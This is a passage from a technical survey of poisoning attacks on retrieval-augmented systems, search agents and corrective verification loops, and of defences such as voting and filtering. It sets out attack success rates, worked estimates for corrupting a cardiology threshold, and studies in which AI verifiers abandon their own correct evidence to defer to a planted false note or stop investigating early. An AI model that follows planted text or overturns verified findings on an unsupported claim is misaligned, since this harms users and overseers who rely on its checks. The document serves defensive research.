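Several newer designs give a model more opportunity to compare sources. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, regard it as an open question whether such designs reduce attacks or only change their form. Korn's experiment is the most direct comparison so far. It used the same model, GPT-5-mini, in four systems:

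- A single-pass RAG system retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- A search agent decides for itself what to search for, and can search again before it answers.
- In a multi-agent debate, each of ten copies of the model reads one passage. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
- A recursive system receives every passage from each article that a broad search touches, typically about 2,600 in all. The model writes code to sort through them and calls itself on selected parts.

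The attacker could add one document per question and knew the question and the right answer, but not which system would read the document. Korn kept only questions for which an ordinary search returned a passage with the right answer, so the systems had access to it. The main attack was a version of CorruptRAG, and all four systems retrieved its documents almost every time. Korn also tested the plain false passages described earlier.

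| System | Right with no attack (%) | CorruptRAG succeeded (%) | Settled on a wrong answer (%) | Plain false passage succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass RAG | 92.0 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 49.3 |
| Search agent | 92.4 | 43.8 | 29.3 | 14.9 |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6 | 45.5 | 1.5 | 44.7 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 24.4 | 29.2 | 16.1 |

The two success columns cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which makes them close to harmful flip rates. The plain-passage column also leaves out cases where the system did not retrieve the passage. The column for settling on a wrong answer comes from Korn's counts of wrong answers under CorruptRAG. It covers all 921 questions, including some that the system would have got wrong anyway, so the recursive system's figure can exceed its attack success rate.

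The debate system settled on a wrong answer in only 14 of its 921 responses, but in over half it presented two or more possibilities without choosing. Korn's success rate must count most of these undecided answers as successful attacks, because the 14 wrong answers could account for only a small part of it. On the same measure, the search agent and the recursive system are almost equal. An undecided answer is much less dangerous to a careful reader than a confident falsehood, though software that needs one value can't use it.

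The debate system also failed to commit to an answer on 41.4% of questions even when the store was not poisoned. Korn rebuilt it with a different model from the one its inventors used, and its results fell well short of theirs, so the comparison may be unfair to debate in general.

Reading more sources helped the recursive system, but Korn could not determine why. The false document was one of about 2,600 passages instead of one of ten, so the model may have received much more evidence for the truth. Alternatively, its method of comparing passages may have exposed the contradiction. The recursive system typically took 79.5 seconds to respond, compared with 11.0 for the search agent and 6.4 for the single-pass system.

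The search agent resisted plain false passages well but was much more vulnerable to the deliberate attack, CorruptRAG. Korn attributes most of the difference to the text itself. Over all questions, CorruptRAG beat the plain passages by 34.5 points against the agent, and more reliable retrieval accounted for only 4.3 of those points. In the single-pass system, retrieval accounted for 18.0 of a 50.2-point difference. In the debate, CorruptRAG was no more convincing than a plain passage once the system had retrieved it. An operator who tests a search agent only with outdated or mistaken documents would therefore underestimate the danger of an attack.

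Korn's agent also did much better than Salesforce's agents, which adopted about 80% of the false answers placed in their search results. The two tests used different models, but they also used different questions. Korn's questions were simple, and the right answers were readily available. The larger Salesforce agent answered only about 22% of its questions correctly even without an attack, so it often had no better answer to compare with the false one. Comparing sources helps a search agent little if it finds only one source that answers the question.

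### What carries over to a corrective loop

Nobody has run these attacks through a complete corrective loop, so any claim about how they would affect one is an inference. Such a loop differs from the systems tested so far mainly in when the software searches, what it searches for, and how it presents the result.

If the loop consults the store only after a flag, a planted document can't affect an answer that passes the check. For an answer that starts out correct, the chance of a successful attack in one round is roughly

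P(false flag) × P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

In the cardiology audit, at most 12% of answers contained a correct claim that the verifier had flagged by mistake. If there were a planted document for every one of those claims, and the loop retrieved it 90% of the time and accepted its content 80% of the time, the attack would spoil at most 0.12 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 8.6%, of answers. In a system that searches the store before every answer, the attack would spoil 72% of answers at the same two rates. Many loops also search the store for the first answer or for the verifier's evidence. A poisoned passage can then make the first answer wrong or cause the flag, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a mistaken flag.

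The query is also harder to predict. In many loops the software searches for a claim that the generator has just written, and the attacker never sees its wording. Suppose an attacker wants to change the threshold for a fast atrial rhythm. The generator might write that an episode "counts when the atrial rate exceeds 170 beats per minute", or it might word the claim differently. But most versions will contain "atrial", "rate" and "beats", because the subject requires them. The SciFact queries are also scientific claims, so the finding that four known words were usually enough is fairly close to this case. The risk is probably lower than that finding suggests, though, because the attacker planted five documents in a small store and needed only a place in the top ten, while the cardiology loop used the top five passages.

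An attacker who knows only the subject could plant a few documents covering its main facts, as in Salesforce's less targeted attack. That attack's success rate was only about 4 points lower than with documents written for the exact question, but it took three documents instead of one. Unpredictable queries therefore seem to increase the number of documents an attacker needs without preventing the attack.

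If an answer keeps failing the check, later rounds of the loop may give the attacker more chances, because the software may search again with a new claim each time. If the searches were independent and each had a 20% chance of retrieving the planted document, the chance of retrieving it at least once in three rounds would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real searches on one subject are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. This added risk applies only to answers that stay in the loop.

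The generator may be more likely to accept a false fact retrieved by the loop than one retrieved by an ordinary RAG system, because the fact arrives as the correction of an error, often with an instruction to fix the answer. In Jeripity Venkata's single-message test, which closely resembled this situation, GPT-5.5 gave up nearly all of its right answers.

The loop may also remove the passages that compete with the planted one. Korn's single-pass system received nine others, while a corrective loop may inject only the best match, or a one-sentence reason based on it. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its learned answer far more often when the context also contained a passage supporting that answer. A loop that shortens its correction to a single fact to save space could therefore discard the passage that would have exposed the falsehood.

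## Filtering and voting as defenses against false documents

A system that retrieves several passages can compare them before it answers, so a single false passage need not decide the result. Voting defenses keep every passage but limit how much any one can affect the answer. Filtering defenses try to find the planted passages and remove them before the generator reads the rest.

### Voting passage by passage

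Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which normally works with ten retrieved passages. It gives the generator one passage at a time, whereas ordinary RAG puts all ten into one prompt. Each prompt requests an answer based on that passage alone, or "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A fixed rule then combines the answers, such as a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. The answers never influence each other, unlike those of the copies in Korn's debate system, so a false passage can corrupt only one vote.

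Suppose the question is when the Battle of Hastings took place. Seven of the ten passages give 1066, two planted by an attacker give 1065, and one describes the Norman ships without a date. The generator answers once from each passage, so 1066 wins by 7 votes to 2, with one "I don't know".

Let k′ be the largest number of poisoned passages that the attacker can get among those retrieved. The attacker cannot change the result if, counting only the clean passages,

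votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Here the clean passages yield seven votes for 1066 and none for any other year. The two planted passages can add at most two votes for the same wrong year, so 1066 wins however persuasive they are and however well the attacker knows the defence. To force a tie, the attacker would also have to replace the passage about ships and two of the accurate ones, for a total of five of the ten passages.

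The guarantee therefore holds only when few passages are poisoned and a larger number of clean ones answer the question. It also protects whatever answer the clean passages support, true or not. If most of those passages are out of date, the vote returns the outdated answer.

Seven supporting passages out of ten is a favourable case. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that, for three sets of questions, on average only 19% to 31% of the documents from a Google search contained the right answer word for word. Others may have supported it in different words, but if only three documents vote for the right answer, two false votes leave it ahead by one, and if only two do, the vote is tied.

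Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords instead, discards the rare ones, and has the generator write a final answer from the rest. For short answers, the default threshold for keeping a keyword is three answers or a fifth of those other than "I don't know", whichever is fewer. In the example, a fifth of nine answers is 1.8, so the filter keeps "1065", which appears in two. The generator then receives both years without their counts and has to choose between them. This version's guarantee covers only questions that the generator answers correctly with every keyword list the attacker could produce.

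Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on two open 7-billion-parameter models, with one passage in ten poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about the news, RobustRAG's guarantee held for 69% and 71% of questions, while the models answered 78% and 81% correctly with no attack. For questions with short free-text answers, the guarantee held for only 26% to 38%. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case. A planted false passage succeeded on 37% to 80% of questions against ordinary RAG and on 3% to 15% against RobustRAG.

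Those tests assumed that the attacker could poison only a small share of the retrieved passages. The more recent *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also aims for provable robustness, has a similar default of eight retrieved passages, of which a fifth, rounded down to one passage, is poisoned. Voting cannot recover the correct answer when planted passages fill nearly all of the search results, as they did in the *PoisonedRAG* test on Natural Questions.

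### Single facts and copied sources

Voting cannot protect a loop that injects a single fact, because there is only one vote. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues point out that if RobustRAG puts all the passages into one group, it becomes ordinary RAG, and one poisoned passage can control the answer. Voting also could not work on the one-sentence reasons in the cardiology loop, which gave the generator no way to detect whether the passages disagreed.

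A loop could vote earlier by checking the claim against each passage separately and injecting a correction only if most passages supported the correction. But this works only if several passages state the fact. In a store like the cardiology team's, with one recommendation per passage, a threshold may appear only once. A single planted passage would then tie the vote, and two would win it. A carefully organised store with no repetition is easy to audit, but it has very few passages that can vote on each fact.

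Repetition helps only if the passages are independent. Suppose an attacker changes the date of a battle in an online encyclopedia and six other websites copy the article. Seven of the ten retrieved passages may now give the false date, although the attacker edited only one page. The formula still holds, but k′ is now seven instead of one. Copying can also make a true answer look better supported than it is, because seven passages copied from one article provide little more evidence than the article alone.

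The method in *ReliabilityRAG* depends on independence in another way. The generator again answers from each document separately, and a small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the generator answers from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the checker makes few enough errors, the chance of a poisoned document getting into the set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. But if the checker misses the contradiction between a false passage and a true one, it will probably also miss it for every copy of the true one.

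With one false document among ten, the method worked well. On short-answer news questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini under ordinary RAG fell from 77% to 45% when the false document ranked first and to 55% when it ranked last. With the consistency check, accuracy was 76% without an attack, 70% with the false document first and 76% with it last.

### Filters that look for signs of an attack

A filter can work even when poisoned passages outnumber clean ones, provided that it can recognise them. Three recent filters look for different signs.

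*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, which looks for odd wording. RAGuard retrieves 15 texts instead of 5, splits each in half, and measures each half's perplexity, or how hard it is for a language model to predict. It removes a text if either half has unusually high perplexity, if the two halves differ unusually in perplexity, or if the text is suspiciously similar to the question. It sets the limits using 1,000 random texts from the store. It then passes the best remaining texts, up to 5, to the generator.

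Under the PoisonedRAG attack, GPT-3.5 answered none of the target questions correctly without a defence, but 97% to 100% of them with the RAGuard filter. The filter missed 4% to 8% of the poisoned texts and removed 3% to 10% of the clean ones. Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when Cheng and colleagues tried two attacks designed to evade the filter, although neither attacker received feedback from it.

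RAGuard's reported removal rates are far lower than its described method implies. The filter is supposed to remove any text more similar to the question than 97.5% of the random sample. Almost all of the top 15 results from a store of 2.7 million texts would exceed that limit, so the filter should remove nearly all of them. The software may work differently from the description, and another team should reproduce the results before anyone relies on them.

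*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) filters documents in two stages. The first removes a document only if it sits in a tight cluster of similar documents and a language model finds its structure of names and relations unlike that of ten documents the researchers had verified by hand. In the second, the model judges whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own parametric knowledge.

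At the heaviest level of poisoning, SeCon-RAG cut attack success against GPT-4o from 64–82%, depending on the question set, to at most 2.4%. Accuracy on clean document stores rose by 5 to 14 points, so the filter probably also removed unhelpful text. The main experiments did not measure how many clean documents the filter removed or include an attacker who knows the defence.

SeCon-RAG protected the small model Qwen-7B better against heavy poisoning than against light poisoning. Attacks succeeded on 2% to 5% of questions at the heaviest poisoning level and on 18% to 22% when only a fifth of the documents were poisoned, probably because a few planted documents form a less conspicuous cluster.

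Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed in *GuardRAG* that poisoned documents written for the same question tend to resemble each other more than genuine ones do. Their system relies on clusters alone. It retrieves ten documents, removes near-duplicates, groups the rest by meaning, and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more documents. It treats a group as more suspicious if it is large, tightly packed and close to the question.

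The table compares the three filters against versions of the PoisonedRAG attack. The ranges cover Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Filter and generator | Attack success, before and after (%) | Accuracy under attack, before and after (%) | Clean documents removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 0; 97–100 | 3–10 |
| SeCon-RAG, GPT-4o | 64–82; 0–2 | 12–30; 82–89 | Not in main results |
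| GuardRAG, GPT-4o | 23–40; 0–8 | 63–73; 84–88 | 3–10 |

These results can't be used to rank the filters, because the tests started from very different conditions. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o 68% of the time in the SeCon-RAG paper and 40% in the GuardRAG paper, where the model also received more clean documents. Defences also tend to look worse in papers that propose a competing one. When Jiao and colleagues planted five poisoned documents per question and gave each defence the top ten results, attacks succeeded against RobustRAG on 30% to 76% of questions and against ReliabilityRAG on 30% to 48%. But neither method's guarantee applies if half the documents are poisoned.

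GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three documents, so it would leave in place the single document planted by attacks such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG. GuardRAG also did less well against an attacker who knew how it worked and could use its feedback. That attack succeeded on 77% of questions without the filter and 23% with it, and accuracy with the filter was 64%. A milder defence-aware attack succeeded on only 6%.

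### When true documents look suspicious

True documents about the same fact also resemble each other. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The search returned five poisoned passages naming Montgomery County, four accurate ones naming Lehigh County, and an advertisement for apartments. GuardRAG grouped the poisoned and accurate passages together and deleted all nine. The generator still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from parametric knowledge, since the advertisement did not support that answer.

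Filtering can lower accuracy even without an attacker. GuardRAG removed 11.4% of ordinary clean documents, and the model answered 90% of questions correctly. Adding paraphrases of accurate passages raised the removal rate to 35.6% and lowered accuracy to 72%. Voting would have benefited from the agreement among those passages, at least if they had come from independent sources. Neither method can distinguish, from wording alone, similar passages by five honest writers from similar passages by one attacker.

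None of these filters would reliably catch an honest mistake. A sentence with the wrong year can be fluent, moderately similar to the question and unlike its neighbours, so it would pass both RAGuard and GuardRAG. SeCon-RAG comes closest to checking whether a document is true, because its second stage compares documents with the model's internal knowledge. On heavily poisoned HotpotQA, attacks succeeded on 8% of questions with the full system, 56% without this stage and 25% without the first. In a corrective loop, however, the same comparison could block a true correction if the facts have changed since the model was trained.

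### Source records and trusted stores

A source record stores where a passage came from, who added it and when. If the records show that six websites copied one article, software can count them as one vote. An operator can also use the records to restrict corrections to approved sources and to trace a false passage to the account that uploaded it. But a record can correctly identify a passage as coming from an official guideline even if that guideline is wrong or superseded. A date shows which edition a passage belongs to, but not whether a newer edition exists.

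A trusted store has the same limits. Checking its contents against the originals, as the cardiology team did, doesn't protect against a later edit or a change in medical advice.

Researchers disagree about whether information such as search rank should affect a vote. Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank and timestamps because an attacker can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues use rank, arguing that search engines have spent over two decades learning to resist manipulation, so getting a false page to the top of the results is much harder than getting it to the bottom. Their argument is reasonable for web search but weak for a private store that ranks documents only by similarity to the question. The PoisonedRAG attack showed that a planted document can often rank first in such a store.

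For larger searches, Shen and colleagues turn trust into numerical weights. Their software repeatedly draws small samples of documents, favouring those with more weight, has the generator answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. If poisoned documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of m documents is entirely clean with probability

P(clean sample) = (1 − η)^m

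With η = 0.1 and samples of two documents, the chance that a sample is clean is 0.81. If the software draws 20 samples, the probability that more than half are clean is at least 97.9%. Once η exceeds about 0.29, the chance of a clean sample falls below one half and this guarantee no longer holds. An attacker therefore gains much more by getting a false document into a highly trusted source than by planting it elsewhere.

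The experiments confirm this. With 50 documents from a Google search, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of the news questions correctly without an attack, 76% with a false document ranked last, and 64% with one ranked first. In a separate test with planted instructions, a document ranked first ended up in the final set for 61.4% of questions, far more often than the calculation above suggests. Shen and colleagues explain that many of the other documents were irrelevant and dropped out, leaving the planted one a larger share of the weight. An attack designed to evade the contradiction check raised the figure to 72.4% but did not lower accuracy further.

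A document's rank is only a proxy for its trustworthiness. RA-RAG, an earlier method, estimates how reliable each source is and weights its vote accordingly. Shen and colleagues note that no one had shown RA-RAG could withstand deliberate attacks.

### Costs in a corrective loop

The papers on RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, RAGuard, SeCon-RAG and GuardRAG all test ordinary question answering, and the first two also test short biography writing. None of these experiments includes a verifier that flags an answer before the system retrieves the documents. The defences' effect on a correction can therefore only be inferred, and there are reasons to expect worse results.

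When a loop uses a claim that gives a threshold of 175 beats per minute as its search query, the passage that corrects the claim may be nearly identical but give 170 instead. RAGuard treats unusual similarity to the query as a warning sign, so it could delete the correction.

Deleting true passages also reduces the number of errors the loop can fix. In the earlier example of a generator that starts at 90% accuracy and always follows its context, one round of correction gained 1.8 points without an attack and lost 1.8 points with one. Suppose a filter stops the attack completely but also deletes the only passage with the true correction in 10% of cases. The loop then gains about 1.2 points. If the filter deletes that passage in 35.6% of cases, which is GuardRAG's removal rate for the paraphrased documents, the loop loses about 0.4 points. An operator should therefore measure both how many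 poisoned documents the filter removes and how many justified corrections survive it.

Voting takes more computation, and a correction loop would repeat that computation in every round. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer a question. With ten passages and three rounds of correction, it would need thirty separate answers for each flagged claim. Using voting only for high-stakes claims, such as drug doses, would reduce the computation but leave the other claims open to a single planted passage.

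## Verifiers misled by notes and polluted evidence

Filters and votes protect what the generator reads, but the verifier reads text too. Its verdict decides which answers the loop rewrites and which it releases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave verifiers a false note about work they could check themselves. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the evidence behind a fact-check with false documents, one at a time. Both studies tested only the verifier, so no generator revised an answer.

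### A false note from an expert

The verifiers in the first study judge AI agents' work on tasks with many steps, such as moving records between databases or fixing software bugs. Each verifier receives the full record of what the agent did and has tools to query the database, open the files or run the code. Developers hope this direct evidence will make the verdicts reliable.

In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The verifier counted the new rows, checked their contents and passed the work with 99% confidence. The researchers then added a sentence to the verifier's instructions saying that an expert had judged the work a failure. The verifier again confirmed that all 200 records were in place, but it failed the work with 70% confidence and wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

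The experiment repeated this comparison on about 980 pieces of work. Each verifier first judged each piece three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The verifier then judged it three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. Programs such as hidden software tests determined whether the agent had succeeded. The note contained no evidence, and it was false whenever the first verdict was right. Brown and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not an attack. An attacker seeking the same effect would need to get one sentence into the verifier's instructions.

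The work came from five datasets: SWE-Bench Verified (500 software fixes), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), and three parts of AJ-Bench (database, file and web-research tasks). The table pools the paper's counts for all five.

| Verifier | Accuracy without a note (%) | Harmful flip rate (%) | Accuracy if notes oppose only correct verdicts (%) | Accuracy if notes oppose every verdict (%) |
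|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 38 | 47.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 28 | 50.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 24 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 11 | 66.8 | 75.1 |

The paper's headline figure is that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus 4.7's average when each dataset counts equally. Results for each model and dataset ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3 on database tasks, where the sample was only 47 verdicts. A developer who chose the most accurate verifier without a note would have picked Opus 4.7, which was the least accurate when notes opposed its correct verdicts.

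Sonnet's low rate may not carry over to other work. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the software fixes and command-line work, and may have favoured its own output. On the other three datasets, its harmful flip rate was about 21%. Some flips in every row may also be due to chance, because the researchers did not run a second set of three judgements without the note.

Both Claude models flipped more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, while the two open models flipped less often in such runs. The correlations are weak, at 0.23 or below for the Claude models, and nobody controlled how long a verifier worked. Difficult cases could take longer and also leave more room for doubt, so the result doesn't show that further investigation makes a verifier easier to mislead. Still, it suggests that just prompting for more investigation is an unreliable remedy.

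### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the note mattered, the team gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed tasks and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and had it mark the kinds it found. They then added a note and measured the share of unmarked kinds that it now marked. 0% means the note changed nothing, and 100% means the verifier marked every kind of error on the list.

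| Feature of the note | Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the errors are present | 46–65 |
| | Asks the verifier to check for them | 22–24 |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80 |
| | Reviewer | 69 |
| | None given | 62 |
| | Automated checker | 54 |
| | Another language-model verifier | 38 |
| Certainty | Definite | 62 |
| | Likely | 41 |
| | Apparent | 35 |
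| | Possible | 22 |
| Placement | Verifier's instructions | 77 |
| | User message at the end | 66 |
| | Inside the record of the work | 34–43 |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so the verifier was responding to the claim, and the source's authority added to the claim's effect. These scores aren't harmful flip rates, because all of the tasks had failed, no answer key listed the true errors, and some of the extra marks may have been correct, particularly when the note was only a request for a check.

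*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that verifiers without tools most favoured answers labelled as from an expert, followed by those from a human, a language model and an unknown source. In the newer results, however, a claim with no source had more influence than one from another language model. A loop that passes verdicts from one verifier to the next may therefore do less harm if it labels them as machine output, although a score of 38% is still a large effect.

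Even when the note's writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete, the note flipped 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over the verifiers and datasets. The confident expert's note flipped 31% by the same average.

Notes alleging failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes alleging success on every type of task except software fixes. The rates were 61% and 34% on database tasks, 50% and 18% on file tasks, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on command-line tasks. On software fixes, they were 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' passing tests made it harder to persuade a verifier to fail that work.

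In a corrective loop with a good generator, biasing the verifier towards failure is more dangerous than biasing it towards success. Across all five datasets, notes alleging failure overturned 43% of Opus 4.7's correct "pass" verdicts, and notes alleging success overturned 25% of its correct "fail" verdicts. The earlier hypothetical loop starts at 90% accuracy and ends at 89.7%. If an attacker attached failure notes to its correct answers and the same 43% rate applied, the verifier would flag about 49% of correct answers instead of 10%, and final accuracy would fall to about 72%. Success notes attached to the wrong answers would lower final accuracy only to about 89%, because few answers are wrong.

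### How the verifiers went wrong

A panel of three language models compared each flipped run with the same verifier's run without the note and assigned the flip to one of three failure modes.

In over-trust, the verifier investigates much as before, reaches the right conclusion, and then reverses its verdict to match the note, as it did with the 200 customer records. This is a clear case of over-deference because the verifier has direct evidence against the claim. A generator that gives in to a false critic often has only its own knowledge to set against the criticism.

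A verifier hallucinates when it invents support for the note. One verifier confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the work for using the wrong folder, even though its own check had shown that the folder was the right one.

In under-investigation, the verifier stops checking too early. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own table of 12. Without a note, the verifier counted the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note praising the work, it looked only at the made-up table and gave 95.

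Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful flips in Sonnet 4.6 and 75% in Opus. The paper's introduction and an appendix attribute the 75% to Opus 4.6, but its section on failure modes lists Opus 4.7. All of the Opus flip rates above are for version 4.7. The open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three modes.

Human annotators reached a conclusion similar to the panel's. Three annotators independently classified 97 flips, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel agreed with 74% of these labels but used the hallucination label far too often, in 26 cases instead of 9.

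Some cases of over-trust are less blatant than the customer records. One agent listed a museum's instrument as a huqin, a family of Chinese fiddles, while the museum calls it an erhu, one member of that family. The verifier usually accepted this as close enough when it had no note but rejected it as an error when it had one. The judgement was borderline, and the note changed it without supplying any new facts.

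### Remedies and what they cost

The note also corrected some verdicts, because it contradicted the verifier's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. About a third of these corrections came from better investigation. In one case, a website had blocked the page needed to check a claim about a film director's list of favourites. Without the note, the verifier assumed the claim was right, but with the note it found an archived copy and saw that the film was not on the list. In the other corrections, the verifier reinterpreted evidence it already had or followed a note that happened to be right.

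The team tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The table's last column is a rough calculation for 1,000 pieces of work. It assumes that the verifier starts with 747 right verdicts, as Sonnet's accuracy implies, and that a note opposes each verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) | Net change in right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 | −59 |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5 | 12 | −7 |
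| Guidance drawn from the verifier's past runs | 8 | 13 | −27 |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16 | 29 | −46 |
| Evidence required for every criterion | 16 | 19 | −71 |

Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies that best prevented harmful flips also prevented more than half of the helpful ones. But a verifier with 75% accuracy has three times as many right verdicts to lose as wrong ones to fix, so the simple instruction still helps considerably overall. Requiring evidence for every criterion was worse than doing nothing, probably because a verifier can misread even the right evidence.

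The trade-off would change if the notes were usually right. A competent reviewer agrees with correct verdicts and objects mainly to wrong ones, so a verifier told to ignore all reviews would lose much of that help. The researchers also wrote the instruction and the guidance knowing what the note looked like, so both may work less well against an unfamiliar note.

Even without an attacker, a corrective loop can mislead its verifier by leaving the last round's verdict in the verifier's context. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested this effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). They had eight models score 20 fixed answers, with and without a failing score from a supposed earlier round. The earlier scores were random, but seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown them. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

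In a separate test on labelled data from industry, misleading earlier verdicts blocked 48% of error corrections and made 10% of correct judgements wrong. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall shift in scores, but it improved accuracy in the industry test. A loop can avoid the problem more reliably by removing old verdicts before the next check, at least when the verifier doesn't need them.

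### One, two or three false documents

An attacker can mislead a verifier by adding a note that states a conclusion or by polluting the evidence the verifier uses to reach its own. The GPE benchmark measures the effect of polluted evidence, using 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. People labelled each claim true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. A fact-checking system then received each claim with three documents, of which zero to three were false. The attacker controls only those documents, and the benchmark does not test whether a search would retrieve them.

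Three kinds of false document contained false claims: fluent misleading articles, passages like those in *PoisonedRAG*, and real articles with important facts changed. A fourth kind contained a planted instruction to ignore the other evidence.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of reaching a verdict. Direct makes one judgement from all the documents. RAFTS builds a case for and against the claim, then judges between them. SAFE splits the claim into single facts and checks each one. STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages before deciding. The middle columns of the table average the results for the three kinds of document that contain false claims.

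| Model and method | No false documents (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Three with planted instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Direct | 52.7 | 41.5 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS | 49.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE | 46.2 | 28.1 | 20.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 52.5 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 15.5 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Direct | 50.2 | 40.9 | 29.8 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
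| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 16.9 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 23.6 | 17.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 9.4 | 42.8 |

Accuracy is low even on clean evidence because a verdict of "mostly true" counts as wrong when the label is "true", so the drop in accuracy is more informative than its level. A single false document among three lowered accuracy by 9 to 35 points, and no method was robust throughout. The simplest method did best on average with one or two false documents. RAFTS did best with three, but with no true evidence left to combine, any right answers had to come mainly from parametric knowledge.

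STEEL resisted planted instructions far better than the other methods, losing only 11 points with GPT-5.4 when all three documents contained them. It had no such advantage against false facts, so a verifier that passes a test for prompt injection may still accept a wrong date or dose. Genuine articles with altered facts, which keep the style of a real source, did the most damage overall.

RAFTS did especially badly with GPT-5.4, perhaps because building a case for each side gives one false document as much weight as two true ones. Many of its verdicts moved only partway, for example from "true" to "half true". When near misses earned partial credit, its average score with one false document was about 65%, down from 82.5% on clean evidence. The harm in a loop would depend on whether "half true" triggers a flag.

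The poor results for SAFE come partly from how it combines its findings. The benchmark also labels 355 single facts within the claims, and SAFE judged these more accurately than any other method in four of the six comparisons with one false document. With GPT-5.4 and one altered article, it got 48.7% of the facts right, compared with 39.2% for the next-best method. A loop that flags single facts might therefore do better than the scores in the table. But SAFE had scored 77.7% on clean evidence, so splitting claims into facts did not protect it from a false source.

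*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when planted evidence equalled 8% of the genuine evidence, a standard attack succeeded on 57.4% of claims against a simple fact-checker, and on 42.4% and 45.3% against two fact-checkers that split claims into parts. Tailored attacks did better against all three. GPE could not have shown a benefit from searching separately for each part, because every method received the same three documents.

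### When the verifier and the generator share a source

The most serious case for a corrective loop is when a single store supplies both the check and the correction. Suppose the generator correctly gives a heart-rate threshold as 170 beats per minute, but someone has changed the stored guideline to 175. The verifier reads the false passage and flags the answer. The generator receives 175 as the correction and rewrites its answer, which the verifier then approves because it matches the store.

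The attack no longer depends on the verifier making an ordinary mistake. That dependence limited the damage to about 8.6% of answers in the earlier estimate for the cardiology loop. If the loop again retrieves the planted passage 90% of the time, and the passage misleads the verifier and the generator 80% of the time each, the attack would spoil 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, of the targeted answers.

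*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes shared-evidence failure, in which a check approves an unsafe action because the evidence it relies on has been corrupted. In a simulated power grid under a stealthy attack, a safety check that used the same evidence as the AI agent approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check with independent meter readings approved 3.1% but also rejected 22% of safe requests. All the requests were deliberately close to the safety limit, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

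Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, measured the same problem in answers about company accounts. For each of 60 questions, they changed one figure in the passage that the small model Mistral-7B would read. Checking that the answer's figure appeared in the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong answers, while checking it against the original passage caught 77%.

The shared check could catch only figures that the model had not copied from the passage, so it found the model's own mistakes but missed the planted ones. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B, the two rates were 68% and 90% on 40 questions. These are upper limits for an independent check, because the one tested always had a correct original to consult.

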